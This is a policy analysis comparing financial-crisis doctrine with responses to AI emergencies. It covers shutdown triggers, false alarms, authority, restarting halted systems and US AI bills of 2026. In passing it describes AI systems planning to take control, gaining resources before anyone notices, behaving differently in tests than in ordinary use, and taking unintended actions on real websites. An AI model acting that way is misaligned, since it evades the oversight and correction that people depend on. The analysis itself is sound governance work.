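These requirements are less like bank capital than the comparison suggests. Capital covers losses after they occur, whereas testing makes a failure less likely but provides no reserve if one happens. Mehta accepts that AI has no lender of last resort. A central bank can supply a failing market with large amounts of money, but nobody has an equivalent tool for a harmful AI system that has spread. He concludes that precautions matter even more for AI than for banking. He responds to the objection that his ratios could give false assurance by saying that regulators should treat them as rough measurements and test them in pilot exercises.

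Gomez and colleagues borrow from finance in a different way. European rules require financial firms to add together computer failures that share a cause, so several minor ones can count as one major incident. Banks also compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed it. Gomez and colleagues suggest the same comparison for AI harms that never stop completely, such as psychological harm to some users.

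In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) study financial crises that AI speeds up. An AI system that decides to sell will try to sell before the others do, so a run that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Regulators would have no time to call bankers and press them to cooperate, as the New York Fed did over LTCM in 1998. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want central banks to create programs that start automatically. If trading systems can predict that the central bank will step in once prices fall by, say, 10 percent, they have less reason to use strategies that profit only from a larger fall.

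This comes close to overwhelming force and relies on the same reasoning, but the emergency is financial and the remedy is still money. Danielsson and Uthemann also warn that traders could exploit a badly designed program.

They are much less enthusiastic about switching off the AI systems involved. A sudden shutdown could leave trades incomplete and make other systems react unpredictably. An ordinary trading halt applies to a whole market, while a switch for one system might not take into account everything that depends on it.

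*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a report for the British think tank Chatham House, looks at the 2008 financial crisis for lessons about institutions. It attributes the success of the response to four conditions: the crisis hurt all the major economies, experts understood how it spread, the necessary institutions already existed, and a few officials had enough authority to act quickly.

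That account is too generous to the officials of 2008, who misread the calm of that spring and lacked important powers until October. People would probably understand an AI emergency even less well at the start, which strengthens the case for the preparations Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, including draft treaties, formal emergency roles for government AI safety institutes, and triggers and shutdown procedures that governments define beforehand.

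None of these researchers discusses Geithner's doctrine, and no one seems to have published an attempt to apply it to AI emergencies. The comparison that follows is this report's own inference from the financial evidence.

### What a pledge can change

A government guarantee can calm depositors, but it usually won't stop a malfunctioning AI system. Trading systems are an exception because a central bank's promise changes which trades make money. Gruetzemacher suggests that good preparation might also deter a system capable of planning to take control, by making its success less certain. Nobody has shown that this would work, and relying on it would be reckless.

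A pledge could still influence the companies that build AI. Suppose two companies would each delay a risky project, but only if the other did too. Each will then do what it expects the other to do, so both may go ahead even though both would prefer to delay. Depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model face the same kind of choice. A believable rule for both companies could produce the delay they prefer.

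Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make companies wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. The shorter wait is consistent with a fear of falling behind rivals, although Anthropic may have had other reasons for it.

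Governments face the same problem with each other. A country that would halt AI development if its rivals did may refuse to go first, and it needs a way to check that they have stopped. Wilkinson and colleagues think the United States and China are currently too far apart for a binding agreement. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest improvement.

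A developer may also not believe a government's threat to shut down an AI system that hospitals and banks depend on. The ECB's threat to stop buying a country's bonds had the same weakness. Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns less harmful through food reserves, secure medical supplies and backup power, so that leaders would be more willing to order them. That would also make the threat more believable.

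### Who has the means to stop AI?

A central bank can create money, but no agency has unlimited means to stop AI. The computers that run it are in many countries and mostly belong to private companies. Gruetzemacher writes that no single country could manage a major incident involving widely embedded systems without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

This puts a government facing an AI emergency closer to the position of South Korea in 1997, which needed its foreign creditors to cooperate. Officials were able to reach most of those creditors by telephone, and a government could reach the few companies that keep the most advanced AI models on their own computers the same way. Models that anyone can download and modify are more like bonds with thousands of owners. Somani and colleagues note that such models are also harder to monitor.

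A halt in one country could also move AI development elsewhere. If only the United States stopped, researchers and investment could go abroad, so a measure that looked decisive in Washington would not be overwhelming worldwide.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by AI agents. Many participants thought the country's current capabilities would not be enough. They also favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI agents themselves. An overwhelming response against the wrong culprit could start a second crisis, a risk that guaranteeing bank debts does not carry.

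The exercises show how people reason under pressure, but the designers decided how far the agents had already spread, so the participants' pessimism about stopping the agents is weak evidence about a real emergency. Their request to have a detailed plan ready before the crisis is more useful because it depends less on the details of the scenario.

### What a halt costs

In a bank run, overwhelming force keeps the financial system working. A decisive halt to AI systems stops them from working, so it is more like the bank holiday of 1933, which closed the banks, than like a guarantee. Unlike a guarantee, which may never be drawn on, a halt causes disruption whenever it is imposed, so the argument for it is that it may prevent much greater damage.

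The harm from stopping AI depends heavily on what stops. Delaying the training of a new model sets its developer back and postpones whatever good the model would have done. Shutting down a model that businesses already use disrupts them immediately, and cutting off power could kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares propose to stop development, which would do far less immediate harm than Gruetzemacher's Class 2 measures. Over many years, though, a halt could mean losing large benefits. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that more advanced AI could bring new cures and faster economic growth.

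An example shows when it makes sense to halt first. Suppose one alarm in ten is real. A graded measure costs 1 unit, stops 60 percent of real emergencies and reveals which alarms were false. An immediate halt costs 20 units and stops 90 percent of real emergencies. If the graded measure fails, officials can still order a halt for another 20 units, but the delay may have made the halt less likely to work.

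| Response | Average cost if an unstopped emergency does damage of 1,000 | Average cost if it does damage of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | 30 | 120 |
| Escalate, and a later halt works 90% of the time | 6 | 42 |
| Escalate, and a later halt works 50% of the time | 22 | 202 |
| Escalate, and a later halt never works | 42 | 402 |

When the damage is 1,000, officials should halt at once only if a later halt would have less than about a 30 percent chance of working. When the damage is 10,000, that threshold rises to about 70 percent. It never rises above 75 percent, however great the damage, because beyond that point two attempts to stop the emergency prevent more disasters than one.

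The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the worst possible damage and think a late halt would almost certainly fail. Gruetzemacher's escalation makes sense only if the larger steps still work after the smaller ones have failed. Somani and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, warning that containment may not work if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

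The example also favors escalation by assuming that the graded measure reveals every false alarm and every failure. In the spring of 2008, officials mistook a lull for a recovery. People could make the same mistake about an AI system and order the halt much later than the example assumes, or never.

### Triggers and false alarms

Like a bank run, loss of control over an AI may have a threshold that makes too weak a response much worse than too strong a one. The threshold would be the point where regaining control goes from extremely difficult to impossible. Officials could not see that point any better than Geithner could see the start of a panic in 2008.

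Gruetzemacher's rule for choosing a class of measures could make officials act too late. Suppose an incident has done damage of 1, the damage doubles every day and a shutdown would cost 64. If officials wait until the damage reaches 64, they act after six days and the total cost, including the shutdown, is 128. If they act after two days, the total is 68. But if the incident would have ended by itself after doing damage of 10, the early shutdown was a mistake, because it cost 64 and prevented damage of only 6. A better rule would compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage that officials expect it to prevent, but they may not be able to forecast that damage.

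Section 13(3) pushed financial officials towards the same kind of delay in early 2008. Gomez and colleagues' triggers for acting before harm occurs would avoid this delay but cause more false alarms.

False alarms matter more for a shutdown than for a bank guarantee, because guaranteeing sound banks by mistake may cost the government nothing, while a mistaken shutdown does as much harm as a necessary one. Suppose a real emergency happens once in ten years, and a monitoring system always detects it but also gives a false alarm on one ordinary day in 1,000. The system would give between three and four false alarms for each real one. If every alarm caused a shutdown, nearly four in five shutdowns would be unnecessary.

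This is why Gruetzemacher generally avoids automatic triggers for Class 2 measures. He would allow them only with extreme thresholds, for cases when people might no longer be able to carry out a shutdown. He also wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the systems if the breaker itself is compromised. That is sensible for one data center, but it adds another source of accidental shutdowns.

Companies might also react to a trigger before it takes effect, as Chinese investors did when they sold ahead of a trading halt. Mehta worries that if stricter rules apply once a model reaches a certain level of ability, companies may race to reach that level first or hide their progress. He would tighten the rules gradually, using measurements from the preceding weeks or months, and keep sudden triggers for clearly dangerous abilities. The risk of early reactions is smaller for circuit breakers on running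 systems that gain nothing by acting before the cutoff, but it could be serious for AI trading systems, which profit from selling first.

### Speed and authority

Existing reporting rules are slow compared with the emergencies researchers have in mind. According to Zhang and colleagues, California requires companies to report an incident within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. A European code of practice allows two days when an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Reports on this timetable can help officials investigate, but they will arrive too late to stop a failure that spreads within an hour.

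Financial authorities can act both quickly and on a huge scale, as those in the United States did over one weekend in March 2023. In an AI emergency, the largest measures would probably be the slowest. An automatic switch in one data center can work in seconds without anyone's permission, but Gruetzemacher's Class 2 measures would need near certainty about the threat and approval from the highest political leaders. Insisting on a decisive halt could therefore lose hours in which a smaller step might have helped.

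Someone who accepts Geithner's reasoning could therefore still want small automatic steps at the start of an AI emergency. The doctrine would require officials to have larger measures ready to follow them, the authority to use those measures and agreement on who decides. Financial officials had no such backup in early 2008, so their escalation stalled when their lending powers ran out.

Chatham House suggests writing the agreements in calm periods, when governments can settle procedures and leave the hardest questions about enforcement for later. This is realistic about diplomacy, but the agreements could end up without enforcement, which matters most. An emergency agreement that nobody can enforce could be as useless as the $10 billion credit that Mexico was unable to use in 1995.

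### Restarting after a halt

Governments can announce a guarantee in an evening but may find it hard to withdraw. Ending an AI halt could also be difficult. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting restrictions before removing the threat would bring the emergency back. After a circuit breaker trips, he would restart systems in a limited "safe mode" while engineers checked them.

In 1933 the government's promise to support the reopened banks mattered more than its hurried inspections. No institution could make a similar promise about AI, because money cannot make a dangerous system safe. People would have to trust the inspection itself, but Somani and colleagues caution that models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

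This gives officials reason to fear a halt they cannot end. If they keep systems off until they are certain the systems are safe, an interruption meant to be short could last for months. If commercial pressure forces an early restart, the halt will have achieved little. Agreeing beforehand on who inspects the systems and what counts as passing would help with both problems, though officials would still need a good test, which may not exist.

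### The measures and bills of 2026

Some graded measures are already in use. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, while continuing to use the models. The suspension resembles the Bank of England's narrow intervention in 2022 because it dealt with the specific route through which harm was reaching outsiders. Because it covered every internal evaluation, staff could not move a risky test to another project. But it applied only to Anthropic, which could reverse it at any time.

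Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic went further in November. According to Parekh, the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This halted one project, and it shows how much less disruptive it is to delay a model than to withdraw one that people rely on. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Their reaction to a six-week delay is weak evidence of how they would react to a long or compulsory halt.

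Besides the waiting period, Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. He would also let the government block risky training. IFP favors a similar conditional approach. It would identify in advance which uses of AI in AI research are too dangerous, and move people and computing power to safety work or useful applications if companies began using AI in those ways. IFP fears that without such preparation, a frightened public would push politicians into crude measures such as a ban on data centers.

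Critics question how much outside restraint Anthropic would accept. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued in October that a leaked draft bill from the company was weaker than one already before Congress and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's proposals, made six weeks later, are more demanding. ARI and its allies object to depending on companies at all, because companies decide how far their voluntary commitments go.

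Three bills in Congress would give the government some of the authority that financial officials lacked in early 2008. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described in July, concentrated on audits, risk assessments and incident reports.
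- **The MONITOR Act** would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

Approval before release is a form of prevention, so it resembles bank supervision more than emergency lending. It does not by itself give officials a way to shut down a model that thousands of companies already use. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. The law would have to specify who could use such a switch, on what evidence, and what would happen to the people and businesses that depend on the model.

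As of early December 2026, none of the three bills had become law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.
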